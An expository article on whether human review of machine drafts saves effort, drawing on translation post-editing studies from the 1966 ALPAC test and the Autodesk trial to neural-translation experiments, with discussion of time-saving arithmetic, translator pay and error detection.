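# Does reviewing AI-generated work save human effort? Evidence from translation post-editing, code review and professional documents

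## What post-editing is and how a time saving is calculated

In post-editing, a person, usually a professional translator, checks a machine translation against the original text and corrects it until it is fit for use. Translation agencies, software companies and international organisations have worked this way for decades because they expect correcting a draft to take less time than translating from scratch. Since large language models came into general use, the practice has spread to other professions. Programmers approve AI-written code, and analysts and doctors sign reports and clinical notes that began as machine drafts.

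Reviewing machine work raises two questions: when checking takes less effort than doing the work, and whether the reviewer still finds the errors that matter. An answer to one is of little use without the other, since any reviewer can save time by reading less. The second question is especially important in the oversight of AI systems, where the reviewer is a safeguard as well as a producer.

Translation has the longest record of people correcting machine work. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, traces the practice to a plan of 1958 for translating Russian scientific articles at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The planners thought that a post-editor would need good English and the technical vocabulary, but no Russian. (Later experiments went against them: editors who could not consult the original did not reliably recover its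 meaning.)

Timed comparisons are nearly as old. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a committee that advised the US government on machine translation, includes a small test with 23 translators. Each translated a 1,135-word passage from a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edited a machine translation of a 765-word passage from the same book. The mean speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks, but the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 to 10.4 words a minute when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. These figures are rough because the translators timed themselves and the passages differed. The report also describes a Georgetown University project that had to resort to post-editing in 1962, after eight years of work. Its post-edited output took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. American funding then dwindled,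 partly because of the report, but the European institutions and the Pan-American Health Organization took up post-editing from the 1970s onwards.

### Machine translation, post-editing and revision

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one natural language into another. Early systems followed hand-written rules, and later ones relied on statistics from existing translations. Neural machine translation, which uses neural networks, has been the standard method since about 2016 and now overlaps with large language models.

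In its post-editing standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) distinguishes two levels. Full post-editing aims at a product comparable to a human translation. Light post-editing aims only at a comprehensible text, so the editor corrects the meaning and leaves clumsy style alone. "Full" and "light" describe the quality the client wants, but people often take them to mean the amount of editing. Nunziatini and Marg (2020), in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*, give an example from their work at the translation company Welocalize, in which someone assumes that a good Spanish draft needs light post-editing and a poor Finnish draft of the same text needs full post-editing. They also found that definitions differ between firms, and that published guidelines differ on whether full post-editing has to match a human translator's style. A time saving measured for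 light post-editing therefore can't be assumed to apply to full post-editing, because the finished texts are meant to differ in quality.

Revision is a second person's check of a finished translation against the original, whether the translation was post-edited or written from scratch. ISO notes that post-editing involves three texts (the original, the machine draft and the final version), and the post-editor is responsible for producing the final version. Terribile (2023) points out in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* that much research on post-editing has assumed that no revision follows. Many clients still pay for it, however. Nunziatini and Marg describe contracts that require a separate review whether or not a machine wrote the draft.

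The standard is being revised. According to Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, the experts in charge began the work in October 2023 because machine output had become much more common in professional translation. They also wanted to replace the term "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to include generative AI. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, released a draft for comment in September with the new term in its title. The distinction between light and full post-editing remains.

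### Three kinds of effort

The usual terms for post-editing effort come from Hans Krings, a German translation researcher, who divided it into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time that post-editing takes. Technical effort is the deleting, inserting and reordering of words. Cognitive effort is the mental work of detecting errors and planning corrections. The three are linked because the time goes partly into typing and partly into thought.

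Koponen warns that translators' own reports of temporal effort, the time they spend, are often incomplete and that accurate records require special software. Researchers commonly measure technical effort by edit distance, the share of characters or words that differ between the machine draft and the final text. One widespread version, HTER, counts the words that the editor added, deleted, replaced or moved. Keystroke logs are more accurate. If a translator rewrites a phrase and then restores the draft, the edit distance is zero, but the log records all the typing.

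Researchers can measure cognitive effort only indirectly. Krings asked translators to think aloud while they worked, which slows them down and changes how they think. Other researchers look for long pauses or clusters of short ones in the keystroke log, though it is hard to tie a given pause to a given mental process. Those who use eye tracking assume that a long or repeated gaze at a word is a sign of difficulty.

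Edit distance leaves out much of the time spent on post-editing, as a test at the software company Autodesk shows. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Plitt and Masselot (2010) split working time into keyboard time and pauses (gaps of more than a second between keystrokes). Keyboard time made up 19 percent of the total in ordinary translation but only 10 percent in post-editing. The other 90 percent of post-editing time presumably went on reading, thinking and looking things up.

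Even so, edit distance is often used to measure total effort. Terribile reports that some agencies use it to set translators' pay. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares language-technology experts with translators by HTER alone, finds a gap of more than ten points, and concludes that the experts needed more effort. The gap shows that the experts changed more, but not which group worked longer. The problem is greater when the reviewer's main task is to approve, because an hour spent confirming that a report is correct produces no edits and so counts as no effort.

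Researchers have extended the study of post-editing effort beyond translation. *Time Is Effort* (2025) concerns the time people need to correct the output of grammar-correction tools, and it also lists work on machine-written summaries. Time is the measure that matters for deciding whether review saves effort, and the other two measures help to explain it.

### The time balance

A person who works from a machine draft spends time on up to four things: asking for the draft, reading and checking it, correcting it, and doing the task over when the draft is too poor to keep. Review saves effort when

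prompting + reading and checking + correcting + (share of drafts rejected × time from scratch) < time from scratch.

Take an invented task that needs 120 minutes from scratch. The table gives the average minutes per task under three sets of conditions.

| | 30 minutes of checking, 10% rejected | 50 minutes of checking, 25% rejected | 60 minutes of checking, 35% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5 | 5 | 5 |
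| Reading and checking | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Correcting | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Redoing rejected drafts | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Total | 72 | 110 | 132 |
| Time saving | 40% | 8% | −10% |

Correcting time is an average over all drafts, including rejected ones, which count as zero minutes. If that average is 25 minutes and the reviewer rejects 10 percent of drafts, the kept drafts take about 28 minutes each on average. If the reviewer rejects 35 percent, they take about 38 minutes.

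The total rises by 60 minutes from the left column to the right, half from slower checking and half from rejected drafts. Slower checking also lowers the rejection rate at which review breaks even, from half of drafts with 30 minutes of checking to a quarter with 60 minutes.

Even if every draft were perfect and needed no correcting or redoing, a reviewer who did not know this would still spend time prompting and checking, which limits the possible saving. In the left column these steps take 35 minutes, so the saving could never exceed 71 percent. In the right column they take 65 minutes, and the limit is 46 percent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) states this limit in general form and adds the time a worker spends waiting for the draft. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, uses a similar balance, in which an expert tries the model,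 reviews the result and does the work unaided if no draft is satisfactory.

The balance includes the time to read a bad draft to the end, although the reviewer may see after a minute that it is hopeless. It also includes the full 120 minutes for redoing the task, although the reviewer knows the material by then. Both assumptions may make review look worse than it is.

In translation, the prompting term is close to zero because the software usually fills in the draft automatically. Translators reject drafts sentence by sentence, deleting the proposed translation and typing a new one. The rejection rate depends heavily on the languages. Koponen cites a survey of European Commission translators in which those working from French into Spanish, Italian or Portuguese rated most machine-translated segments reusable, while those working from English into German, Finnish or Estonian found the output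 good for ideas at most, or not usable at all. The ratings date from 2013, before neural systems.

Whether post-editing saves time can also depend on the tools. In an early experiment by Krings, post-editing took 7 percent less time than translation when the translators used pen and paper, but 20 percent more when they used a computer, according to *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019).

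The time to translate from scratch, on the right-hand side of the inequality, depends on which tools the translator has. "From scratch" means without a machine draft, but professionals usually still have dictionaries and a translation memory, which stores earlier translations and suggests matches for similar sentences. Läubli and colleagues gave their translators these aids both with and without a machine draft, and note that this makes the baseline faster than in tests where translators had only an empty text box. The same machine draft will then appear to save less time.

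A revision stage also changes the percentage saved. Suppose a colleague spends 30 minutes revising the text, however it was produced. The task in the left column then takes 102 minutes instead of 150, and the saving falls from 40 percent to 32 percent.

### Throughput gain and time saving

Studies of translation usually report speed, in words per hour, and this leads to a common error. A throughput gain is the percentage increase in work done per hour. A time saving is the percentage fall in the time for the same work. If throughput rises by a fraction *g*, the same text takes 1/(1 + *g*) of the former time, so

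time saving = 1 − 1/(1 + *g*).

A throughput gain of 40 percent saves 29 percent of the time, a gain of 66 percent saves 40 percent, and a doubling saves half. The two figures are nearly equal for small changes, but the difference widens as the gain grows. Plitt and Masselot correctly converted their translators' average throughput gain of 74 percent into a saving of 43 percent of translation time.

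Published studies often report the throughput gain as a time saving. Terribile's analysis of one agency's records of 90 million words reports "time-savings of 66%", but this was the rise in words per hour, and the time saved was 40 percent. Läubli and colleagues write that time savings in a test on literary texts doubled from 18 percent with statistical machine translation to 36 percent with neural, but these figures are also gains in speed. Translators went from 503 to 685 words an hour with the neural system, which saved 27 percent of their time. The 18 percent gain with the statistical system saved 15 percent, so the time saving nearly doubled.

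A time saving can also be misreported as a throughput gain. The four slowest translators in the 1966 test went from 5.3 to 8.5 words a minute, a throughput gain of 60 percent. ALPAC reported a 37 percent gain in output, which is roughly the share of time the translators saved.

Averaging over many tasks can also mislead. Suppose a 20-minute task takes 30 minutes with a machine draft and a 200-minute task takes 100. The average of the two ratios is 1, which suggests no saving, yet the total falls from 220 minutes to 130, a saving of 41 percent. Lijo recommends comparing totals, since an employer who asks how many hours a tool saved is asking about totals. Averaging the ratios instead measures the effect on the typical task, and one measure can show a saving while the other shows a loss.

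### Time saved and errors let through

All of these calculations assume that the finished work is equally good either way. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who receive the same machine draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six minutes. The careless analyst's measured time saving is much larger, but the brief still contains the two wrong figures, and somebody else will spend time on them later.

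Lijo therefore proposes measuring both the time saved and the change in the share of finished pieces that contain a defect. An independent auditor checks for defects without knowing which pieces began as machine drafts. When review is faster but lets more defects through, dividing the minutes saved per task by the additional defects per task gives the break-even time for fixing a defect. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix. In the invented example with 50 minutes of checking, review saves only 10 minutes per task, so the same three defects per hundred lower the break-even time to 333 minutes, about five and a half hours.

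## The Autodesk test and the industry figure of 40 percent

In a test at Autodesk, machine drafts saved 43 percent of translation time. The test is one of the best-documented sources for a figure near 40 percent. Its result is out of date because it dates from the years of statistical machine translation, but its method still matters because many current claims rest on weaker measurements.

### The test of 2010

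Autodesk translated its software from English into up to twenty languages and wanted to know how much money machine translation would save. Plitt and Masselot, who worked there, found the existing tests unusable. Some used atypical translators or left out passages that looked unsuitable for a machine. Others assumed the trade's rule of thumb of 2,500 words a day instead of timing ordinary translation. Some researchers who did measure time relied on the translators' own records. Plitt and Masselot also listed commercial bias as a problem.

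For their own test, they trained Moses, an open-source statistical system, only on Autodesk's translations up to the end of 2008. They then picked random sentences from the new material of 2009. A sentence counted as new if the translation memory held no match of 75 percent or more, because translators would otherwise start from the stored translation.

Three agencies that regularly worked for Autodesk supplied twelve translators, with each agency assigning one each for French, Italian, German and Spanish. The translators got simple instructions and no training. Over two days they translated some texts without machine drafts and then post-edited others, almost 145,000 words in all. Purpose-built software logged keystrokes and pauses for every sentence and hid the timer from the translators.

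Plitt and Masselot discarded the work of one translator, who had left formatting tags uncorrected. The other eleven all worked faster with a machine draft. Their throughput gains averaged 74 percent and ranged from 20 to 131 percent, so they saved between 17 and 57 percent of their time. Slower translators gained more than fast ones, as in the ALPAC test of 1966, but at Autodesk the fast ones gained too.

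Post-editing cut keyboard time by 70 percent and pause time by 31 percent. Pauses originally took up most of the working time, so shortening them accounts for about two-thirds of the time saved. Together the two reductions saved 38 percent of working time, somewhat less than the reported 43 percent. The reported figure may be higher because it averages individual throughput gains, which gives extra weight to the translators who gained most.

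Autodesk's quality team reviewed samples from ten of the translators without knowing which texts were post-edited. The team rated every job average or good, which was enough for publication. It marked more sentences for correction in the texts translated from scratch than in the post-edited ones, which surprised Plitt and Masselot.

Two features of the test could have affected the result. All the translators did the unaided work first, so they knew the software and the subject better by the time they post-edited. Plitt and Masselot also removed every sentence that took more than five minutes. These made up 1.6 percent of the sentences but 22 percent of the recorded time, and nothing in the source text explained the delays. Many of the delays were probably interruptions, but the cutoff would also have removed any sentence where a translator spent six minutes puzzling over a bad draft.

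The test conditions also favoured machine translation. Autodesk releases most of its products once a year, so the system had been trained on translations of earlier versions of the same software, which had the same technical terms and many similar phrases. Plitt and Masselot mention no translation memory or glossary in the test software, and without them translating from scratch was probably slower than usual. They warned that their figures might be of limited use to other companies. The gain also varied within Autodesk. *Perception vs. reality* (Gaspari, Toral and colleagues, 2014) reports that throughput rose by 37 to 92 percent in a later test there with nine language pairs, a time saving of 27 to 48 percent.

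### What the 40 percent counts

Similar figures soon circulated widely. Koponen cites a claim that post-editing raises a translator's output from 2,000 to 3,500 words a day, which again cuts translation time by 43 percent. Another common figure is 5,000 words a day, but that rate depends on experienced post-editors, a system trained for the subject and sometimes a source text edited in advance to suit the machine.

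Companies now often advertise a lower price. Two translation agencies do so in The Translation People's *Machine translation post-editing for speed, scale and confidence* and Dynamic Language's *From Machine Translation to Market Domination*. A third agency, PoliLingua, works through an example using a 10,000-word technical manual. The newsletter Slow Boring also gives a price difference in *How human translators are coping*, and GALA, an industry association, relays a software vendor's result in *How AI Is Boosting Productivity, Not Replacing Translators*.

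| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The Translation People | up to 40% | reduction in the client's cost |
| Dynamic Language | 30–50% | reduction in the client's cost |
| Dynamic Language | 60% | reduction in turnaround time |
| PoliLingua | 33–47% | reduction in price, from $0.15 to $0.08–0.10 a word |
| PoliLingua | 50–60% | reduction in working time, from 2,000 to 4,000–5,000 words a day |
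| Slow Boring | about 40% | reduction in the client's price |
| GALA | 39% | advantage of one product over ordinary post-editing |

Only PoliLingua's example lets us calculate the translator's time, and its round numbers are illustrative. The vendor's 39 percent uses ordinary post-editing as the baseline, so it doesn't apply to translation from scratch. RWS, a large translation company, claims a significant rise in productivity but gives no number.

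A price cut of 40 percent is weak evidence that the work takes 40 percent less time. The agency may pay its translators less per word or drop a revision stage. Turnaround time is no better as evidence, because it also depends on how many translators share the job and how long the text waits between them.

Even companies with very large records may be unable to calculate how much time post-editing saves. Kirchner (2020), in *Insights from Gathering MT Productivity Metrics at Scale*, describes more than two years of automatic time-tracking at the computer company Dell. Post-editors working into Brazilian Portuguese reached 2,147 words an hour, not counting research done outside the editing window. Dell had decided not to track translation from scratch, so Kirchner relied on an industry assumption that post-editing is faster whenever the translator changes less than half of a segment. By that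 rule, post-editing was faster for 81 percent of French segments and 76 percent of German ones. Translators left 1,890 of the German machine-translated segments unchanged, and the software logged no working time for 1,389 of these, which suggests that the translators approved them without looking at them. This slightly inflates the measured speed.

Guerberof Arenas (2020), in *Pre-editing and post-editing*, notes that company reports of high gains often lack detailed data for confidentiality reasons, and that live projects involve too many variables to isolate a cause. She still considers this evidence highly relevant because it covers large volumes of real work in many languages.

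Companies admit that post-editing can fail to save time. Nunes Vieira and Alonso (2018) interviewed 30 translators, managers and technology specialists in eleven countries. Firms that had adopted machine translation five or six years earlier often reported no gain at first, or a smaller one than they had hoped. One firm had stopped working for a client because the drafts were too poor to justify the reduced rate. PoliLingua warns that in a badly organised workflow, administration uses up the time the machine saves. *The translation industry's dirty little secret*, a 2017 blog post from the translation tool MateCat, recommends logging editing time to find out whether machine translation helps or hurts productivity.

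The published evidence only partly supports a contrast between an industry figure of 40 percent and an academic range of 0 to 20 percent. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) cites two academic studies. A 2013 experiment by Läubli and colleagues found time savings of 15 to 20 percent between German and French in a realistic working environment, and a study by García found only marginal gains between English and Chinese. The paper also cites an industry claim that productivity increased two- to threefold, which would be a time saving of 50 to 67 percent. The academic figures are lower than the industry figure, but the industry figure is well above 40 percent.

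The lower end of the academic range also has some support. Koponen describes two studies that found no significant gain, though the participants in one had no post-editing experience and those in the other were trainees. The Autodesk result came from a company but appeared in a research journal, and Guerberof Arenas calls the separation of industry from academic research somewhat artificial because the two often work together. She says gains depend on customised systems, suitable texts, certain language pairs and translators who are trained for the task or open to it. These conditions probably explain more of the difference in results than who ran the test.

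### How the saving enters pay

Most translators are paid by the word, and agencies usually pay a lower rate for post-editing because they expect it to be faster. A discount leaves the translator's hourly income unchanged only if post-editing saves the same percentage of time. At a 40 percent discount, a translator who saves 20 percent of the time earns a quarter less per hour.

Translators would have to save a great deal of time to offset some recent rate cuts. In June 2026 the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that a subtitling agency had lowered its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. To earn the same per hour, a translator would have to save 70 percent of the time, more than anyone saved in the Autodesk test. One translator reported cuts of about 50 percent per word for legal, financial and academic texts.

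*How do LSPs compute MT discounts?* (Scansani and Mhedhbi, 2020) describes how the translation company Acolad sets the discount, using two tests for each machine translation system. In the first, a linguist rates every sentence in a 3,000-word sample by the amount of editing it needs, and Acolad converts the ratings into a percentage of the full rate. The formula includes a penalty for the worst sentences, to cover the time spent reading a useless draft. In the second, a post-editor corrects 5,000 words at the full translation rate and records the time. Acolad assumes that translation from scratch proceeds at 357 words an hour, so if post-editing takes 70 percent as long, the test gives 70 percent of the full rate. Acolad then averages the two results and rounds up in the translator's favour. For four systems, this gave between 63 and 81 percent of the full rate, or discounts of 19 to 37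 percent.

Pay matches time only if the assumed speed of translating from scratch is right. Acolad assumes 2,500 words in a seven-hour day, a rule of thumb whose use in earlier tests Plitt and Masselot had objected to. If a translator does 500 words an hour from scratch and 605 when post-editing, the speed Acolad measured for an English–German system for fashion texts, post-editing saves 17 percent of the time. The discount for that system is 37 percent, so hourly income falls by 24 percent. For a translator who post-edits at the same speed but manages only 300 words an hour from scratch, the same discount would raise hourly income. Scansani and Mhedhbi acknowledge that they did not measure speed from scratch and attribute this to limits of time and money.

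An alternative is to ask translators what discount they would accept. Scansani and Mhedhbi describe an experiment in the MateCat project in which translators could either translate 1,000 words or post-edit a text and be paid as if they had translated fewer words. The organisers raised the pay for post-editing until three-quarters of the translators chose it. For some languages this happened only when post-editing paid more than translation, so they gave up on setting discounts this way.

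Other companies calculate pay from edit distance after the work is done. One manager told Nunes Vieira and Alonso that the firm pays a percentage of the full rate based on the number of changes. Translators object that this leaves their research and thinking unpaid. Terribile calls the practice unfair and warns that it may encourage translators to make unnecessary changes. Terribile found only a weak link between edit distance and speed, and in the Autodesk test the fastest post-editor also made the most changes. Nunes Vieira and Alonso recommend that companies never use edit distance as the only basis for pay.

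Drafts that need no changes are particularly hard to price. *Bad Data, Good Insights*, published by the translators' platform ProZ, describes a LinkedIn poll on what share of the full rate translators should earn for confirming a perfect match. Only 30 percent of respondents chose a figure between 10 and 60 percent. A rate based only on edit distance would pay nothing for this work.

The companies' main argument is that income per day matters more than the rate per word. One firm told Nunes Vieira and Alonso that its post-editors earned more per hour than its translators, and some freelancers agreed that post-editing pays well when the draft is good. Another manager observed that the advantage disappears once customers notice the higher speed and ask for lower rates. MateCat argues that a company with logs of editing time for millions of words can predict how long a job will take and set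 a fair rate. Time logs avoid the main fault of edit distance, but many translators find them intrusive, and timers that stop when the keyboard is idle can miss time spent thinking. One manager had a simpler arrangement, in which translators stop when they reach the expected time and the two sides then renegotiate.

Translators also say the work is harder. One English-Chinese translator told the Financial Times that thorough checking was two or three times as hard as translating, because it requires reading two texts closely at once. In a survey by Acolad (2025), one respondent said post-editing was often harder than translating from scratch, especially for creative texts, while many others said they worked faster.

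### Perceived and measured speed

Gaspari and colleagues tested whether such impressions match the time actually taken. Their participants were 20 journalists, editors and other staff at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision. All had experience of translation, but none had training in post-editing. They worked on articles about news, history, films and television personalities from the two organisations' public wikis. Each of the four language directions had about 6,000 words. A statistical machine translation system produced the drafts, and the post-edited text had to be good enough to publish. One person translated each sentence from scratch and another post-edited the machine version. The participants switched roles between texts.

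In a questionnaire, participants rated which method was faster on a scale from 1 (post-editing) to 5 (translation from scratch). The table shows their average ratings next to the measured changes.

| Direction | Change in throughput | Change in time | Perceived speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | +13.6% | −12% | 2.25 |
| English to German | +3.5% | −3% | 4.2 |
| English to Dutch | −7.9% | +9% | 4.75 |
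| German to English | −19.2% | +24% | 4.0 |

Post-editing therefore lost time in two of the four translation directions. Gaspari and colleagues removed as outliers two German-to-English texts that took more than seven seconds a word. The loss in that direction would probably have been different if they had kept them.

The participants were right about three of the four directions. They were wrong about English to German, where most thought translation from scratch was faster although post-editing was slightly ahead. Gaspari and colleagues converted the measured times to the five-point scale and found that the participants' answers on speed favoured translation from scratch by an average of 0.79 points more than the times did. Some translators at Autodesk made a similar mistake when they reported losing time on long sentences, which the logs did not confirm. Software developers in a later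 trial made the opposite mistake, believing that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The study was small, with five respondents for each direction, so differences between individuals could explain a gap as small as 3 percent. Gaspari and colleagues attribute the losses partly to a lack of training and expect gains to grow with practice. But Koponen cites a 2014 study in which experienced post-editors were not significantly faster than novices.

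Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred translating from scratch, and three preferred post-editing. Nobody translating from Dutch to English preferred post-editing, even though it saved the most time there. Most of those in that group with an opinion on speed thought post-editing was at least as fast, so they evidently disliked it for some other reason. Guerberof Arenas cites several studies in which post-editing took more mental effort than translation, and a discount based on time saved doesn't pay translators for that extra effort.

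## Controlled comparisons with neural and large language model translation

Five experiments from 2018 to 2022 timed professional translators with and without neural drafts, which are more fluent than the statistical drafts in the Autodesk test. The average time saving ranged from 3 to 63 percent, depending on the translators, the languages and the tools. Only one small experiment appears to have made the same comparison with drafts from large language models, so there is little evidence on how much time current systems save.

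### Five experiments with neural drafts

Läubli and colleagues tested the four in-house translators of Migros Bank in Zurich, two working from German into French and two from German into Italian. Each translator worked for an hour on each of four texts about funding and investing, two with neural drafts and two without. They had the bank's translation memory and terminology database for all four texts, and saw a machine draft only where the memory held no match of 80 percent or more. They had already post-edited output from the same systems for three months.

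The other four experiments provided no translation memory. In *Post-editing Effort of a Novel With Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, Toral, Wieling and Way (2018) had six literary translators translate a chapter of the fantasy novel *Warbreaker* into Catalan. Every ten sentences, the translators switched between translating from scratch, editing a statistical machine translation and editing a neural one. Both systems were trained on more than 100 million words of fiction.

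In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues asked 15 post-editors to produce Czech translations of the same 99 English passages. The passages came from news articles, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. For each document, a post-editor started from one of 13 machine drafts, a finished human translation displayed like a machine draft, or an empty field.

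In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, ten translators translated 200 sentences from news articles, alternating between blocks of ten with machine drafts and blocks of ten without. The researchers then excluded one translator, who had accepted 68 percent of the drafts unchanged. *DivEMT* (2022) covers six languages, with three translators for each. All 18 worked on the same 112 short English texts from sites such as Wikinews and Wikivoyage. They edited drafts from Google Translate or the open multilingual system mBART-50, or translated from scratch.

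| Experiment | Translators | Words per hour from scratch | Words per hour post-editing | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Läubli and colleagues, German to French | 2 | 585 | 934 | 37% |
| Läubli and colleagues, German to Italian | 2 | 453 | 495 | 8% |
| Toral and colleagues, English to Catalan | 6 | 503 | 685 | 27% |
| Zouhar and colleagues, English to Czech | 15 | 600 | 617 | 3% |
| *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* | 9 | 359 | 979 | 63% |
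| *DivEMT*, six languages, Google Translate | 18 | 480–1,074 | 738–1,722 | 22–53% |
| *DivEMT*, six languages, mBART-50 | 18 | 480–1,074 | 588–1,302 | 8–44% |

The Czech figure averages the times for all 13 systems. Zouhar and colleagues concluded that translating from scratch was not significantly slower than post-editing. The 8 percent saving for Italian at the bank was not statistically significant either. The speeds in different rows are only roughly comparable, partly because Läubli and colleagues tried to count only the words that the translation memory had not supplied.

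At the bank, experts who did not know which translations had begun as machine drafts rated them about as highly as the others. Five evaluators of the Hindi translations had no clear preference, though they saw only 47 pairs of sentences. The DivEMT and novel-translation experiments did not assess the finished texts, so some of the time saved there may have come from accepting lower quality.

### Why the savings differ

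The bank's translation memory is probably one reason its translators saved less than the Hindi translators, who had none. But it can't be the main explanation for the whole spread in savings, because the bank's French translators saved 37 percent with a translation memory, while the Czech post-editors saved almost nothing without one.

The two language pairs at the bank differed greatly even though the source texts and software were the same. Läubli and colleagues had about 385,000 segments of banking text to train the French system and 187,000 for the Italian one, and the Italian drafts were worse. Screen recordings also showed that the Italian translators made more stylistic changes.

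The time saved also depends on how fast translators work from scratch. The Hindi translators averaged only 359 words an hour without a draft, the slowest baseline of the five experiments. Three of the original ten had less than two years' experience. If they had translated at 503 words an hour, like the Catalan translators, their actual post-editing speed would have saved 49 percent of their time instead of 63 percent.

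#### Languages and texts

*DivEMT* allows the best comparison of languages because everyone translated the same English texts. The savings in this table come from the average speeds.

| Target language | Words per hour from scratch | Time saving, Google Translate | Time saving, mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 528 | 53% | 44% |
| Dutch | 816 | 53% | 37% |
| Arabic | 786 | 40% | 20% |
| Ukrainian | 480 | 35% | 18% |
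| Turkish | 1,074 | 30% | 15% |
| Vietnamese | 612 | 22% | 8% |

The paper suggests that post-editing saves more time when the target language is related to English and its words have few forms. Italian and Dutch fit this explanation, but it is less clear whether Vietnamese does. Its words barely change form, and the paper reports a 23 percent throughput gain with mBART-50, more than for Arabic, Turkish or Ukrainian. However, the average speeds imply a gain of only 9 percent, the smallest of the six languages. For several languages, the reported gains differ from those implied by the speeds by up to 18 percentage points, probably because they were averaged differently.

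Each language had only three translators, so differences between people can look like differences between languages. The Turkish translators worked more than twice as fast from scratch as the Ukrainian ones, and the usual linguistic explanations don't account for this. Still, all 18 translators were faster with drafts, although four thought they were slower.

In the novel experiment, the advantage of neural drafts shrank as sentences got longer and disappeared for long sentences. Sentences in *Warbreaker* average 12.5 words, compared with 16.8 in twelve well-known novels that Toral and colleagues used for comparison. The 27 percent saving may therefore be too high an estimate for novels with longer sentences, at least with systems of that generation.

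Technical vocabulary can slow post-editing in some languages. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* cites a 2015 experiment in which students post-edited part of a textbook on bioelectromagnetism into seven languages. The work took three to five times as long when the target was an Indian language. The Hindi experiment used news articles partly to avoid this problem, so its 63 percent saving probably doesn't apply to technical texts.

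#### Individual translators

With only two translators per language at the bank, each person had a large effect on the result. The two French translators saved 24 and 47 percent of their time with machine drafts. One Italian translator saved 24 percent, but the other took 9 percent longer. That translator produced translations of above-average quality, and Läubli and colleagues suggest that machine drafts may help less when a translator aims for the best possible text.

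One French translator post-edited one text at 1,237 words an hour, far above any other speed in the test. Without that hour of work, the average French saving falls from 37 to 30 percent.

The Czech experiment had more participants, but its baseline was weaker than their number suggests. Zouhar and colleagues divided the 99 passages among eight documents and arranged them so that nobody received the same kind of draft twice. As a result, only eight of the 15 participants translated from scratch, and they did so for one document each. The measured time also depends on how the researchers treated interruptions. They capped the pause before the first edit at ten seconds per word, and they acknowledge that the choice of filter significantly affects the result.

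Instructions may matter as much as ability. Post-editors spent 8.0 seconds a word on drafts from one of the Czech systems. In a later stage, reviewers were told to correct only true errors and leave matters of taste alone. They received unedited drafts from the same system, mixed with texts others had already post-edited, and spent 4.0 seconds a word. The reviewers and post-editors were different people, so the instructions may not account for all of the difference.

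#### Drafts accepted unchanged

The Hindi experiment also recorded how many drafts each translator accepted without any edits. Those who accepted more drafts generally saved more time.

| Drafts accepted unchanged | Translators | Time saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −8% |
| 2–3% | 3 | 42–51% |
| 16–20% | 3 | 63–80% |
| 25% | 2 | 70–80% |

Accepted drafts can't account for all the time saved. One translator accepted only a quarter of the drafts but saved 80 percent of the time. Even if the accepted drafts took no time at all, this translator must have edited the rest in about a quarter of the time needed to translate them from scratch. A high acceptance rate may simply mean that a translator makes few changes to any draft.

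In *DivEMT*, translators left about 25 percent of Google Translate's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, but about 3 percent of its Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones. Dutch and Italian also had the largest time savings. The drafts may have been better in those languages, or the translators may have been less demanding.

An editing log does not show whether an unchanged sentence was correct or whether the translator failed to check it. The researchers in the Hindi study removed the translator who accepted 68 percent of drafts and kept those who accepted 25 percent. That seems reasonable, but any cutoff is partly arbitrary and affects the average saving.

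### Why quality scores barely predict editing time

Developers often compare translation systems by BLEU, an automatic score that measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human translation of the same text. Companies would like to use such scores to predict how much time a better system will save. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers deliberately made statistical systems worse by varying amounts and found that each additional BLEU point reduced editing time by 3 to 4 percent.

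Zouhar and colleagues found no such pattern with neural systems. The table shows some of the drafts they tested.

| Starting text | BLEU | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring system | 25.4 | 5.1 |
| Microsoft | 33.1 | 6.0 |
| System with the slowest post-editing | 35.7 | 8.3 |
| System with the fastest post-editing | 36.4 | 4.1 |
| System that translates whole documents | 37.4 | 8.0 |
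| Google | 37.6 | 4.5 |
| Empty field | – | 6.0 |
| Human translation | – | 3.2 |

Post-editing the lowest-scoring system took less time than translating from scratch, while post-editing two of the better-scoring ones took considerably more. Across all 13 systems, editing time rose slightly, by 0.04 seconds per word, with each additional BLEU point. Among the eight best systems, it fell by about half a second per word. Zouhar and colleagues think this contradiction shows how uncertain the relationship between BLEU and editing time is.

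BLEU predicts how much of a draft people change. In the Czech experiment, drafts from higher-scoring systems needed fewer edits. But typing accounts for only part of the editing time, as in the Autodesk test, and mistakes in neural drafts can be hard to spot because the text often reads well even when the meaning is wrong.

In the experiment on translating a novel, neural drafts reduced keystrokes by 23 percent and the number of pauses, a sign of thinking, by 42 percent, but the remaining pauses were 25 percent longer on average. Pauses took up about 65 percent of post-editing time, slightly more than in translation from scratch. The translators typed much less new text but used the navigation keys almost three times as often.

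A score based on the edits themselves predicts time somewhat better. In the Hindi experiment, the researchers compared each draft with its post-edited version and found correlations of about 0.55 between the amount of change and the editing time, so the amount of change accounts for roughly 30 percent of the variation in time. The score is available only after the editing is finished, so a company can't use it to predict what a new system will save.

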